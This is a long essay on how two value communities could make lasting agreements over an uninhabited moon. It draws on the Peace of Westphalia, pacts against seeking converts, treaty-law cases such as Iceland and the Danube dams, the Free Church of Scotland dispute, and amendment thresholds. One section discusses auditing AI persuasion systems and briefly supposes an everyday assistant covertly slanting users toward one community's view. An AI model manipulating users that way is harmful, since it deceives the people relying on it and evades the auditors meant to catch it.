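After 1648, a ruler who changed religion could no longer make his subjects change with him. Cantoni gives the example of Saxony, whose Lutheran rulers became Catholic in the hope of gaining the Polish crown. Its cities had no Catholic church until well into the nineteenth century. The rule was weaker in the Palatinate, a Calvinist territory that a Catholic branch of the ruling family inherited. The outcome there depended on whether the imperial court would act and whether other princes' threats were credible.

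Individuals gained some freedom too. People whose religion had no established rights in 1624 could worship at home, attend public services nearby, and send their children to schools of their own confession elsewhere. Their neighbours could not bar them from guilds, inheritances, hospitals or graveyards because of their faith. The protection was incomplete, because another article still referred to lords ordering dissenters to emigrate.

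Westphalia therefore fixed property and public worship much more firmly than private belief. A and B could similarly fix the protected 60% and leave their members free to change sides. The deal would have to specify who may act for A as people leave. Westphalia dealt with this by applying the ecclesiastical reservation to both confessions, so that a prelate of either one who converted to the other lost his office.

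In A's case, anyone with the power to release B would lose it if they stopped valuing the empty moon. This would protect A from the danger that Cologne illustrates, but it could also prevent A's members from acting on a sincere change of heart. The Westphalian rule applied even if the clergy entitled to elect a prelate converted along with him. If all of A's 300 remaining members lost interest in the moon, a strict version of the rule would leave nobody with the authority to release B, and the moon would stay empty without benefiting anyone.

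The treaty also protected each confession from being outvoted. When the members of the Imperial Diet, the Empire's assembly, divided into a Catholic and a Protestant party, they had to settle the matter by agreement, not by majority vote. Under the same rule, B's 700 members could not outvote A's 300. But the rule covered religion and all other matters on which the assembly could not be considered one body. A party could therefore try to block an ordinary measure by treating it as a confessional dispute. The negotiators could not agree whether majorities should decide taxes.

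Both peaces were officially temporary, lasting until Christians reunited, or forever if that never happened. This wording let each side sign without admitting that the other's church was legitimate, since each could expect reunion on its own terms. A and B could use similar wording, with A expecting B to revere the moon one day and B expecting A to lose interest.

The Library of Congress' *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017) notes that the Osnabrück treaty shaped the Empire's constitution until the Empire dissolved in 1806. The treaty required magistrates to stop anyone from preaching, teaching or writing against the settlement, which may have helped it last but is hard to defend. By Paine's reasoning, if later generations may not argue against a law, their silence is weak evidence that they accept it.

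### How long the confessional map lasted

The religious map changed little over the next two centuries. Cantoni compares the official religion of territories in Westphalia, in north-west Germany, after 1624 with a Prussian census from 1849. These are some of his figures.

| Territory | Official religion after 1624 | Share of people with that religion in 1849 |
|---|---|---|
| Prince-Bishopric of Münster | Catholic | 94.9% |
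| Duchy of Westphalia | Catholic | 90.0% |
| Minden and Ravensberg | Protestant | 97.2% |
| County of Mark | Protestant | 78.1% |
| Dortmund | Protestant | 71.1% |
| Lippstadt | Protestant | 40.5% |

Lippstadt, a town of fewer than 5,000 people, was an exception. Across all the territories in the comparison that had a single official religion, 90% of the population still belonged to it 225 years later.

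The pattern also persisted after the Empire ended. Ortiz-Covarrubias (2026), in *Legacies of the Reformation*, finds a correlation of 0.77 between whether a West German municipality was historically Catholic and the share of Catholics living there now. Spenkuch used a survey of 13,411 German-born adults from the 2000s and found that those living in counties that were Protestant in 1624 were 16 to 26 percentage points more likely to call themselves Protestant than those in historically Catholic counties, depending on which other factors he controlled for.

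The map lasted after 1806 for reasons other than the law. Families passed on their religion, and until the nineteenth century most peasants could not move freely. The largest break came when the Second World War drove millions of people from their homes. One confession accounted for over 90% of residents in 247 German counties in 1939, but in 82 by 1946. In East Germany, decades of communist rule left most people with no religion.

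This persistence does not prove that the settlements succeeded. The Peace of Augsburg did not survive the Thirty Years' War, even though the religious map it had created remained almost intact. Westphalia has a better claim to success, because it governed relations between the confessions for more than 150 years, but it is hard to separate the effect of its terms from that of the combatants' exhaustion.

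The map also doesn't show that people got the religion they wanted. Spenkuch cites historians who estimate that only about 10% of the population took a lasting interest in the ideas of the Reformation, yet as much as 80% belonged to a Protestant church by the end of the sixteenth century. He concludes that most conversions must have been involuntary. The converts' descendants may have been sincere Protestants, but they inherited a choice that a prince had made, sometimes for the sake of an alliance.

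The map can also stay stable while belief declines sharply. In 2022 about 23% of Germans were Protestant and 21.5% were Catholic, while 52% had another religion or none. The correlation of 0.77 compares places, so it would not change if the Catholic share halved everywhere. Similarly, the border between the moon's settled and unsettled parts could stay in place for centuries while almost everyone stopped caring about it.

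Old allegiances can affect matters that nobody negotiated over. *Who voted (and didn't) for Hitler, and why?* (Spenkuch and Tillmann, 2017) reports that religion was the best single predictor of how strongly a constituency voted for the Nazis, and that Catholic regions were more resistant. Ortiz-Covarrubias finds that support for Germany's main centre-right parties is still 1 to 2 points higher on the historically Catholic side of the old borders. If A and B fix their memberships, they may also be fixing political alliances they can't foresee.

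### Promises not to seek converts

In a non-proselytization clause, communities agree not to seek converts among each other's members. An early example in the Augsburg treaty said that no ruler was to induce another ruler's subjects to change religion, or to protect them if they did. Modern editors have treated this clause as a ban on force. One heads it "Prohibition of Religious Coercion", and an edition at the University of Oregon calls it a "Ban Against Forcible Conversion", but these headings are not in the original. Because "induce" could cover a sermon as well as a threat, the clause leaves open whether rulers had promised to stop persuading people or only to stop forcing them. Later agreements have had to deal with the same question.

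In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, Protestant missions often divided territory among themselves, an arrangement called *comity*. In 1901, for example, American missions in the Philippines assigned most regions to one denomination each and left Manila open to all. This kept them from building rival chapels in the same villages and let them spread a few missionaries over a larger area. They still sought converts from the Catholic majority, because the pact restricted only competition among the missions that joined it.

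Comity agreements made a convert's denomination depend largely on where the convert lived, much as at Augsburg. The people affected seldom had much say. In 1914, US mission boards meeting in Cincinnati reassigned regions of Mexico among their denominations, and some Mexican congregations had to change denomination. Such agreements also came under strain when converts moved to another region and wanted a church of their own denomination there, or when missions arrived that had never signed.

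In the 1980s, Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormons), was building a study centre in Jerusalem, and many Orthodox Jews feared that it would become a base for missionaries. The university and the church made a one-sided promise that it would not, and students at the Jerusalem Center must promise not to proselytize in Israel. The church regards missionary work as a religious duty, so this was a real concession, but it covered only one country and brought something valuable in return. The promise is fairly credible because breaking it would put an expensive building and the university's welcome in the city at risk.

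In 1993, Catholic and Orthodox representatives issued a joint statement at Balamand, Lebanon, on their dispute over Eastern Catholic churches, which keep Orthodox forms of worship but accept the pope's authority. The statement rejected the old method of bringing Orthodox communities into union with Rome and said that Catholic pastoral work no longer aimed to move believers from one church to the other. It also recognized the right of Eastern Catholic churches to exist and the freedom of individuals to choose between the two churches without outside pressure.

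The Balamand statement was a promise about what the churches would try to do, and a person who wanted to convert still could. A and B could similarly agree to accept people who come to them but not seek them out. Such promises are hard to check because conversions can rise even if neither side seeks them. The statement also needed acceptance from churches on both sides, and some rejected it. A delegate could have the same problem if it signed a pact that A's local groups didn't feel bound to follow.

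In *Kokkinakis v. Greece*, also decided in 1993, the European Court of Human Rights considered how far a state may restrict conversion. Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, had visited the home of an Orthodox cantor's wife and discussed religion with her. Greek courts convicted him under a law against proselytism. The European court ruled by six votes to three that Greece had violated his freedom of religion.

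The judges left the law in place. They distinguished bearing witness to one's faith from *improper proselytism*, which could include offering material or social advantages to gain converts, or putting improper pressure on people in distress or need. A state could punish improper proselytism, but the Greek courts had not shown how Kokkinakis had used improper means. In a later Greek case, *Larissis* (1998), the court accepted that air force officers could be punished for trying to convert airmen under their command, because the airmen could not easily leave the conversation.

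### The persuasion race

Suppose A and B each spend 10 on winning converts from the other, and each gains as many people as it loses. Their sizes don't change, so a mutual ban would save them the 20 they spend between them.

Neither community can safely stop campaigning for converts unless the other stops too. Suppose that when only one side campaigns, it wins converts worth 15 to it and the other side loses 15. The results below are net of the cost of campaigning.

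| | B campaigns | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **A campaigns** | A: −10, B: −10 | A: +5, B: −15 |
| **A abstains** | A: −15, B: +5 | A: 0, B: 0 |

A and B are each 5 better off if they campaign, whatever the other does, so both campaign, although both would prefer that neither did. A pact has to remove the gain of 5 from cheating. If an inspector catches a quarter of violations, the fine must be at least 20, so that the expected penalty is at least 5. If shares of the moon depended on membership, converts would be worth more and the fine would have to be larger.

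The gains may not cancel. Perhaps A has better persuaders, or just better arguments, and expects to win converts worth 12 more than those it loses. After each side spends 10, A is 2 ahead and B has lost 22. A would refuse a simple ban, but B could pay it anything between 2 and 22 to accept one, and both would be better off. B would in effect be paying A not to tell B's members something they might find convincing.

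The table leaves out a loss to members. The communities save the money, but their members no longer hear arguments they might have wanted to hear. Businesses that divide a market among themselves also save on advertising, and few people would take that as evidence that their customers benefit. Leaders of A and B who fear losing members have a motive to agree to a ban for their own sake.

The ban would also tend to shield the deal from criticism. If B's campaigners had an argument that would convince most of A's members that empty moons don't matter, a ban in year 0 might keep those members from hearing it for forty years. A delegate that bargains for idealized members should be especially wary of the ban, since careful reflection requires hearing the other side. A delegate that serves present members might welcome the ban as a way to preserve their values, but the ban would do this by controlling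 what later members can learn.

### Banning persuasion or only deception

A and B could instead ban deception and pressure but allow honest argument. To compare the two bans, let h be the value of honest arguments to the people who hear them, d the harm from deception and pressure, and s the amount the communities would still spend on campaigning under the narrower ban.

Compared with having no pact, a total ban that works perfectly saves 20 and prevents harm of d, but loses honest arguments worth h to members, for a gain of 20 + d − h. A narrow ban that works perfectly prevents the same harm and keeps the honest arguments, but the communities still spend s on making them, so the gain is 20 + d − s. The total ban is better only if h is smaller than s.

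If s is 12 and h is 5, the total ban gains 7 more than the narrow one. If h is 18, the narrow ban gains 6 more. But h is hard to measure after a total ban, because people can't judge the value of arguments they have never heard. This is a reason to start with a narrow ban, which lets members find out what honest persuasion is worth to them.

No real ban would work perfectly. A total ban is easier to apply once the facts are known, since any attempt to recruit breaks it. A narrow ban requires judging what counts as pressure, and the Greek courts failed to show pressure even with witnesses to a particular conversation. But a total ban forbids much more, and enforcing it would mean watching ordinary friendships between A and B, since friends are often the ones who change people's minds.

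Some intermediate rules would be easier to accept. B's campaigners could answer questions from A's members but never start the conversation, or they could stay away from certain places, as the Mormons agreed to do in Israel. The communities could also ban paid campaigns but allow private conversation. That would stop much of the wasteful spending and still let arguments spread by word of mouth, but it would favour the side with more members.

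The timing of a pact matters when a new means of persuasion is spreading. Rubin (2015) estimates that having a printing press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1560 by 19 percentage points within the Holy Roman Empire. The effect weakened over time, which suggests that the press did more to spread Protestantism than to sustain it. The legal settlements could preserve the gains that the press had helped produce. If B gets better AI persuaders first, it may want to campaign hard for a few years and then propose a ban, with the new membership figures as the baseline. A should therefore ask for a pact before the campaign, or for a reference date that precedes it.

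### What monitors could check when AI does the persuading

No one recorded the conversation when Kokkinakis visited the cantor's wife. An AI system can keep a complete record of every conversation, which would make some promises much easier to enforce. Inspectors could also read B's instructions to the system and examine whether B trained it to win converts or to answer accurately. They could send in test users who pretend to be grieving or short of money and see whether the system exploits their situation or offers them benefits for joining B.

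Factual deception is probably the easiest violation to find, since AI persuades people mainly with checkable claims. A second system could compare these claims with agreed sources. It would have more trouble with true statements chosen to mislead, or with moral claims such as "an empty moon is a waste."

Inspectors could read a random sample of conversations instead of all of them. If B's system broke the rules in one conversation out of every 200, a sample of 600 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. But the sample would have to come from all conversations, and B might keep the worst ones off the record. A's members may also object to anyone reading what they said in private. The communities could jointly choose an AI auditor to read the sample and report only violations, but they would then need to trust the auditor.

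Unofficial persuasion is much harder to monitor. A member of B could run an ordinary model at home to write messages to friends in A, and B's leaders could deny knowing about it, perhaps truthfully. An assistant that A's members use for cooking or tax advice could also favour B's view of the moon in small ways, without asking anyone to join. Testing the same model with matched questions about both communities might provide the best evidence. It could reveal a consistent slant, but it wouldn't show whether B had put it there.

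A pact should therefore make each community responsible for any system it pays for, instructs or trains, and leave other persuasion outside the agreement. A fall in A's membership shouldn't count as proof of a breach. People may leave because B deceived them or because they have thought about the moon and changed their minds, and a penalty based on membership numbers alone would punish B in either case.

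## When obligations survive a change in the party that made them

In year 40, B's members might argue that too much has changed for the promise to apply, or that they aren't the party that made it. States have made both arguments in court, and a church has made a version of the second.

### Changed circumstances in treaty law

Some treaties contain escape clauses. Where a treaty has none, a state that wants to leave because circumstances have changed usually relies on Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The article, as published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980), allows this only if the change is fundamental and the parties did not foresee it. The original circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of what they still have to do.

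B would probably struggle to meet the requirement that nobody foresaw the change. If the delegates had discussed forecasts of A's decline in year 0, B could hardly call the decline unforeseen in year 40. Better forecasting could therefore make deals harder to escape.

B could call the old balance of membership an essential basis of consent only if the delegates had based the 60% on headcounts rather than on A's veto.

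The last condition is the hardest for B to meet. Article 62 is about what a party has to do, and B's later members still only have to stay off 60% of the moon, even if they mind the restriction far more than the signers did. B would have a better case if it had promised to keep the protected area free of debris and a collision in orbit had made the job a hundred times larger.

Article 62 has two exceptions that apply even when a change meets every condition. A party can't use it to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary. The edge of the protected area might count as a boundary if the deal gave A the 60% as its own territory, but probably not if nobody governs the empty part. A party also can't rely on a change that resulted from its own breach. If B had agreed not to deceive A's members and then won many of them over with lies, B could not cite A's shrunken membership as a reason to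 leave the deal.

A state that thinks it has met the conditions must still notify the other parties, give its reasons, and normally wait at least three months before withdrawing. If another party objects, the parties must seek a settlement, and if they haven't reached one after a further twelve months, any of them can start conciliation. The conciliators' report isn't binding, so two communities that want a final decision would have to name an arbitrator themselves.

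### Iceland's fishing limits

In 1961 Iceland and the United Kingdom settled a dispute over fishing. The UK accepted an Icelandic fishing zone of 12 nautical miles and new baselines that enlarged it by 5,065 square kilometres, and agreed to withdraw its boats over three years. In return, Iceland agreed that either side could take a dispute over any further extension to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Ten years later Iceland announced that it would extend the zone to 50 miles. It told the Court that the 1961 agreement had ended and refused to appear.

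Iceland argued that increased fishing around its coasts released it from its promise to accept the Court's jurisdiction. It also seemed to argue that it had made the promise in return for a 12-mile fishing limit, which many states, including the UK, now claimed for themselves. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973), the Court rejected both arguments by fourteen votes to one. To release a party, a change has to turn the obligation into "something essentially different from that originally undertaken", and Iceland's obligation had stayed exactly the same. Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice compared Iceland to a buyer who sees prices fall after a purchase and may find this galling, but can't demand the money back.

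The UK had already kept its side of the agreement, and Iceland had enjoyed the benefits. The Court also thought it would be "particularly inadmissible" to let a party in Iceland's position cancel what it had promised in return. B is in much the same position after forty years of building that A could have vetoed.

This matters more because, under Article 70 of the 1969 convention, parties to a treaty that ends no longer have to perform it but keep the rights and legal positions that earlier performance created. If B escaped in year 40, it would keep its buildings, and A probably would not recover its veto. Under Jefferson's principle, A would at least have regained its veto over new projects.

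The Court was deciding only whether it could hear the case, and its ruling did little to restrain Iceland, which claimed a 200-mile fishing limit in 1975. States can often ignore rulings against them. B would find it much harder to ignore a mistaken ruling if an AI system enforced its deal with A.

### A treaty that outlived communism

In 1977, communist Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. It is a better test of changed values than fishing limits, which had little to do with ideology. In 1989, as communism was collapsing, Hungary suspended its part of the work and later abandoned it, citing risks to the environment and to Budapest's water. Czechoslovakia prepared an alternative project on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty, and that October Czechoslovakia diverted between 80 and 90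 percent of the river's water.

In *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), Hungary argued before the International Court of Justice that a treaty to build dams had been a vehicle for "socialist integration", which no longer existed, and that both parties had become market economies. It added that the dams would be less profitable than expected and that people now knew more about the environmental damage. The Court accepted that politics had been relevant when the two states made the treaty. But the treaty's purposes were to produce energy, control floods and improve navigation, and the Court found that neither the political conditions nor the economic system was linked closely enough to these purposes to be an essential basis of consent. It also found that the fall in profitability didn't transform the obligations, and that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, since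 the treaty contained clauses for taking such developments into account.

A treaty can still bind two states after each has abandoned the ideology under which it signed. By analogy, if B's members come to see settling the whole moon as a duty, they are still bound by the deal.

The analogy with the Danube treaty is weaker if A's values are the ones that change. People of any ideology can want flood control, but an empty moon mattered mainly to people who shared A's founding value. If everyone in A lost interest, the deal would lose its purpose in a way that the Danube treaty did not. Even then, Article 62 would probably not help B, because B's remaining obligation would be the same as before, and B would have to ask A for a release.

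The Court also held that the treaty was still in force even though both states had broken it. It worried that letting states discard a costly, partly completed agreement because each had violated it would set a bad precedent. The two states could still end the treaty by mutual consent, but Hungary could not end it by pleading an emergency. Necessity can excuse a failure to perform, but the duty returns when the emergency is over. Similarly, if B's settlers were dying of thirst, they might be excused for taking ice from the protected area, but they would have to stop once they had another supply.

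These rules show how firmly states can be held to a promise after their values change, but not that holding them to it is fair to the people who inherit the promise. States have a strong interest in stable treaties, and the Court cited that interest when it reserved Article 62 for exceptional cases.

### When the party itself disappears

Hungary remained the same state when its government changed, but Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of 1992. Hungary argued that even if its own attempt to end the treaty had failed, the treaty ended when Czechoslovakia did. Slovakia replied that it had inherited the treaty.

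The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* leaves open what happens to a treaty when one state succeeds another. The *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (1978) covers these cases, and treats former colonies differently from the parts of a state that has split.

A new state that was a colony or other dependent territory starts with a *clean slate*, meaning that a treaty doesn't bind it merely because the ruling power had applied the treaty there. The new state can join many multilateral treaties by giving notice, but a treaty with one other country continues only if both countries agree.

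When a state splits, its treaties generally continue to bind each part. The states concerned can agree otherwise, and a treaty lapses for a part if continuing it would defeat the treaty's purpose or radically change how it operates.

Territorial arrangements survive in both cases. A new state inherits the boundaries set by treaty. It also inherits certain restrictions on land use, because those restrictions attach to the land.

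The clean slate makes sense because colonial powers signed treaties for people who had no part in choosing the government. People in an independent state that later splits are assumed to have had a say in the government that signed, but this may not be true. Czechoslovakia was a one-party state when it signed the dam treaty in 1977, and ordinary Slovaks probably had little more influence over it than many colonial subjects had over their treaties. The convention's test is a territory's legal status, which is much easier to establish than how much influence its people had.

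The convention gives a clean slate to peoples who were governed from outside, not to each new generation of a self-governing people. It therefore doesn't support the dead-hand objection, which would free people born into B after the signing. B's closest equivalent to a people governed from outside would be a settlement whose residents it ruled without giving them a vote. If those residents became a separate community, they would have a strong claim to reject deals B had signed for them.

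If B's 700 members simply split into two communities, each would inherit the promise. Otherwise B could escape by dividing itself on paper.

But even the settlement that never had a vote might not be free to build on the protected 60%, since a restriction on the use of a moon is much like one that attaches to land. The people with the least say could therefore have no more freedom than the signers on the question that matters most to A. A could rightly reply that a restriction on land is of little use if it disappears whenever the land changes hands, but those people would still have had no say in the restriction.

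In 1997, the International Court of Justice treated the territorial rule as customary law, which can bind states that never joined the convention, and relied on it to hold that Slovakia had become a party to the Danube treaty. The court did not decide whether the rule that treaties continue when a state splits was also customary law.

The distinction mattered because few states have joined the convention. It needed fifteen parties to enter into force, which took until 1996, and it still has only about two dozen. Hungary told the Court that it had never signed or ratified the convention. Most states that split or gain independence therefore have to rely on custom and negotiation. A and B would be unwise to assume that an accepted default rule will determine what happens if one of them breaks up.

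### Which part of a divided community is the community

If B owes A restraint and then splits, both halves of B can owe the same restraint. A split in A causes a different problem, because B needs to know which half can release it from the obligation. The Free Church of Scotland had a similar dispute over who owned its property.

The founders of the Free Church of Scotland left the established Church of Scotland in 1843 in a dispute over lay patronage, the right of patrons such as landowners to choose ministers. They were theological conservatives, as *Christian Doctrine and Judicial Review* explains, and they still believed in an established national church. In 1900 a very large majority of the Free Church united with the United Presbyterian Church to form the United Free Church. Most United Presbyterians thought churches should be independent of the state. A small minority of the Free Church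 refused to join, and claimed that the majority had forfeited the Free Church's property by abandoning its principles.

The minority lost in the Scottish courts. According to Wikipedia (2008), Lord Low held that the church's assembly had the right, within limits, to change its position. On 1 August 1904 the House of Lords, then the highest court of appeal, reversed the decision by five votes to two and awarded the minority everything. According to the summary of *Bannatyne v Overtoun*, the question was which group had kept most faithfully to the church's fundamental tenets, regardless of size. Lord Davey, one of the judges, described the court's role as a humble one, which was to decide whether people were using the property as the founders had intended, not whether a doctrine was true.

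The Spectator concluded in *The Decision Against the United Free Church of Scotland* (1904) that no church could change its creed at its own discretion unless it had a deed specially reserving that power.

Suppose 270 of A's 300 members vote in year 40 to sell its claim to the moon and spend the money on parks at home, and the other 30 object. Under the House of Lords' test, the 30 are the true A, so they keep the whole claim and only they can release B. Under Lord Low's approach, the 270 might be able to sell, depending on how much A can change and still be A.

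The 30 seem to have the better argument if A is defined by its founding value, since the 270 no longer hold it. Under that definition, A could shrink but never change its values, because anyone who gave up the founding value would stop counting as a member. The founding value may also be hard to identify. If the original 600 cared about wild places generally, the 270 may be just as loyal to them as the 30. An AI delegate that interviewed every founder would leave much better evidence than the Free Church had, but the interviews might show that the founders never agreed.

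Treaty law treated Hungary as the same state after it gave up communism, but the House of Lords held that the Free Church's majority was no longer the Free Church, at least for the purpose of owning its property. A value community is more like the church, whose trustees held its property for a particular set of beliefs, than like a state, which consists of a territory and its people, whatever they believe.

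That comparison can't help B much. If most of B's members abandoned its founding value, they might say they were no longer the B that made the promise. But by the same reasoning, they would have no right to B's nearby buildings, which would belong to whoever still held the old value.

### Parliament divides the property

The Free Church had won far more property than it could use. According to a 1910 newspaper account in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, it had only 51 ministers and 180 congregations. A Royal Commission found that the Free Church could not adequately carry out all the trusts attached to the property, and in August 1905 Parliament passed the *Churches (Scotland) Act* to divide the property between the two churches.

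The Act gave the task to commissioners whose decisions no court could review. By March 1906 they had listed more than 700 church buildings for one side or the other, according to Hansard (1906), the record of parliamentary debates. The Free Church did fairly well in money, receiving an allocation of £484,508, according to the Free Presbyterian Magazine's *Notes and Comments* (1908). It did less well in some towns. In November 1906 an MP complained that it had received no building in Aberdeen or Leith, where the United Free Church had 26 and 15 churches respectively.

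The reason for dividing the property would not apply well to A. A small church can't fill hundreds of buildings or find ministers for them, but an empty moon needs no staff, so 30 people can keep it empty as well as 300 can. They might struggle to defend it against B, though a reliable AI enforcer could do that for them.

An arbitrator could still divide A's claim by headcount. The 270 would control 54 of the 60 percentage points and could sell them, leaving 6 points protected. This treats A's present members equally, but the sale would open nine-tenths of the protected area against the wishes of the only people who still hold the value the deal was meant to serve. If the arbitrator gave the 30 everything, nine-tenths of A's members would have no say over its most valuable possession.

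Parliament could impose a division because it had authority over both churches. A has no such authority above it unless the delegates create one, so they should specify in year 0 who may act for A if it splits. If they reserve that power for members who still hold the founding value, somebody has to judge which members do. The Free Church faced that question again after its victory, when it split again and a Scottish court had to consider, in 2005, two rival groups' claims to be the true Free Church.

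## How hard a deal should be to amend

After settling who may act for each community, the delegates must decide how many of those people must agree to change the terms. Suppose 35% of B's members want to change the deal at the start, and support rises by one percentage point a year as newcomers replace the signers. Support reaches half after 15 years, two thirds after about 32 and three quarters after 40. The threshold therefore determines roughly how long present members will govern later ones.

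In general, support that starts at s% and rises r points a year reaches a threshold of T% after (T − s)/r years.

| Share that must agree | Years needed at 1 point a year | Years needed at half a point a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 15 | 30 |
| Two thirds | 32 | 63 |
| Three quarters | 40 | 80 |

If support for a change grows by one percentage point a year, a three-quarters rule leaves most of B living for 25 years under terms it would like to change. If support levels off at 70%, the change eventually passes under a two-thirds rule but never under a three-quarters rule. Nobody in year 0 can forecast the rate of drift very far ahead, so the delegates can't be sure how strict a given threshold will turn out to be.

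They also have to say whether the fraction is of all members or only of those who take part. Hungary requires two thirds of the members of parliament present for some laws and two thirds of all members for its constitution, according to the *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011) by the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law. If 180 of A's 300 members vote, two thirds of the voters is 120, but two thirds of all members is 200, which A couldn't reach even if every voter agreed.

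### Delays, second votes and vetoes

A high threshold blocks lasting changes of view as well as temporary ones. Requiring a second vote some years after the first is a better way to tell them apart. Suppose A votes every four years on whether to release B from its promise. Most members are against it, but events give each vote a one-in-five chance of passing anyway. Over ten votes, the chance that at least one passes is 89%. If two consecutive votes must pass, the chance falls to 27%. When members really have changed their minds, requiring a second vote delays the release by only four years, whereas raising the threshold from a simple majority to two thirds would delay it by 17 years in the example above.

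A delay may also help against AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months. A second vote a year later would therefore largely escape the effects of a short campaign, though it wouldn't help much against a continuous one.

Another option is to require the consent of those a change would affect. In Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026), Beáta Bakó suggests that new electoral laws in Hungary should require approval by referendum, and that any transfer of local governments' powers to the central government should require approval from a share of local governments.

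The United States has an extreme version of this rule. Under Article V of its constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Small states had insisted on equal votes as a condition of joining the union, much as A insisted on the 60% before giving up its veto. In 1790 Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, and in 2020 California had nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming, but each state still has two senators. A state has little reason to give up its equal vote, so letting the group that benefits from a term veto changes to it makes the term almost impossible to amend.

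There may be a way around the Senate clause. The constitutional scholar Richard Albert argues in *America's Amoral Constitution* that every rule in the US Constitution can be amended. If he is right, one ordinary amendment could repeal the clause and another could then change the Senate. A and B can prevent this by making the amendment rule as hard to amend as the term it protects.

Even the ordinary American procedure lets a small minority block a constitutional amendment. Justice Antonin Scalia once calculated that less than 2% of the population could do so, according to Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments*. He was presumably counting bare majorities in the 13 smallest states, since an amendment needs the approval of 38 of the 50 states.

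Germany bars some amendments absolutely. Its Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity and democracy or the division of the country into federal states. Most of the rest can change with two thirds of both houses, and parliament has amended it more than sixty times. Even the protected core may not last forever, because the final article says the Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. (Lawyers disagree about whether the core would limit that constitution too.)

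Germany's bar partly protects later citizens' ability to decide things for themselves. A permanent ban on settling a moon takes a decision away from later members, so the German example gives it little support. A and B could more easily justify an absolute bar on expelling members before a vote or falsifying the rolls.

An absolute bar on amendment doesn't guarantee that the terms will last, either. John Locke's 1669 constitution for Carolina was meant to be unamendable and to last forever, but it didn't stay unamended or in force for long, as Albert recounts in The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*.

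Amending a deal between two communities also requires the counterparty's consent. Suppose 10% of A's members initially support releasing B from a deal, and support rises by one point a year, reaching half in year 40. Whether B's members reach their own threshold in year 15 or year 32, B stays bound until A agrees. B can therefore safely decide by simple majority. A higher threshold in B would not protect A any further, and it might stop B from accepting a change that A had offered.

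A's own threshold matters much more because a release may lead to settlement that nobody can undo. A could require two votes several years apart to reduce the protected area but only one to enlarge it.

### Voting rules that survive a vote on themselves

Members can also try to change the threshold itself. Barberà and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, treat a constitution as a pair of voting rules, one for ordinary business and one for amending the constitution. They call a constitution *self-stable* if the society would not vote to change it under its own amendment rule.

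In an earlier version of their paper, Barberà and Jackson consider a society that uses the same rule for both purposes. Each voter has a favourite threshold and, roughly, likes other thresholds less the further they are from it. In some such societies, no rule is self-stable.

For example, suppose A has a council of five that approves small research projects. Three councillors think two votes should be enough to approve a project, and the other two think it should take three. If the same threshold applies to changing the rule, the two cautious councillors can raise it from two to three, and the other three can then lower it again. Thresholds of one, four or five wouldn't last either, because all five councillors would prefer to change them.

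A separate amendment rule requiring four votes ends the cycle. The council keeps whichever threshold it already has, because neither group can get four votes to change it.

*Choosing How to Choose* proves that self-stable constitutions always exist. For example, if amendment needs unanimity, one person who likes the current rule can preserve it. A rule can therefore be stable without being good. Stability also depends on what people want at the time, so a rule that would survive a vote in year 0 may not survive one in year 40. If the council requires three votes for a project and one of the cautious councillors comes to prefer two, there are now four votes for the change.

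### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. The match with Jefferson's nineteen years is a coincidence. If the risk of replacement were the same every year, fewer than one in four would last 40 years. Albert says in his interview with The Sun that constitutions in democracies last 43 years on average.

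The same three political scientists found in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) that wars and other crises destabilize constitutions, but design also seems to matter. They link longer lives to inclusion (wide participation in making the constitution and in politics afterwards), specificity (detail) and flexibility (how easily people can adjust the constitution as circumstances change). In the Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, they report that constitutions last longer with judicial review and a relatively low threshold for amendment. They explain that people have to replace a constitution that is too rigid to adjust. The US Constitution is an exception, having survived with little inclusion, specificity or flexibility.

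This is evidence against the idea that the hardest deal to amend will last longest, but it isn't proof. Countries whose citizens broadly agree may both choose flexible rules and have little reason to replace them. Lasting longer also isn't always better. And a deal between A and B differs from most constitutions because two communities have to keep wanting it, rather than one.

Formal thresholds may not determine how often people amend. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton find that the amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than *amendment culture*, people's shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* reports a ranking that puts Germany, Japan and the United States among the countries whose constitutions are hardest to amend. Yet Germany has amended its constitution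 more than sixty times since 1949, while Japan went more than 75 years without amending its postwar constitution.

But Ginsburg and Melton measure attitudes indirectly, by the rate at which a country amended its previous constitution. The United States scores zero for amendment culture because it never amended the Articles of Confederation. The Articles required every state to agree to any amendment, so the score may reflect that rule more than an attitude. Countries also often carry the old amendment rule into a new constitution, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of attitudes. The finding is a reason not to rely on a threshold alone, though it doesn't show that thresholds are unimportant.

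### Hungary's two-thirds laws

Hungary has required two-thirds votes for certain laws since its transition to democracy around 1990. The aim was to make parties compromise on matters such as courts and elections. After Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in 2010, it renamed these *cardinal laws* and extended them to policies such as pensions and some taxes. The title of Molnár (2026), *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét*, translates as "Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments."

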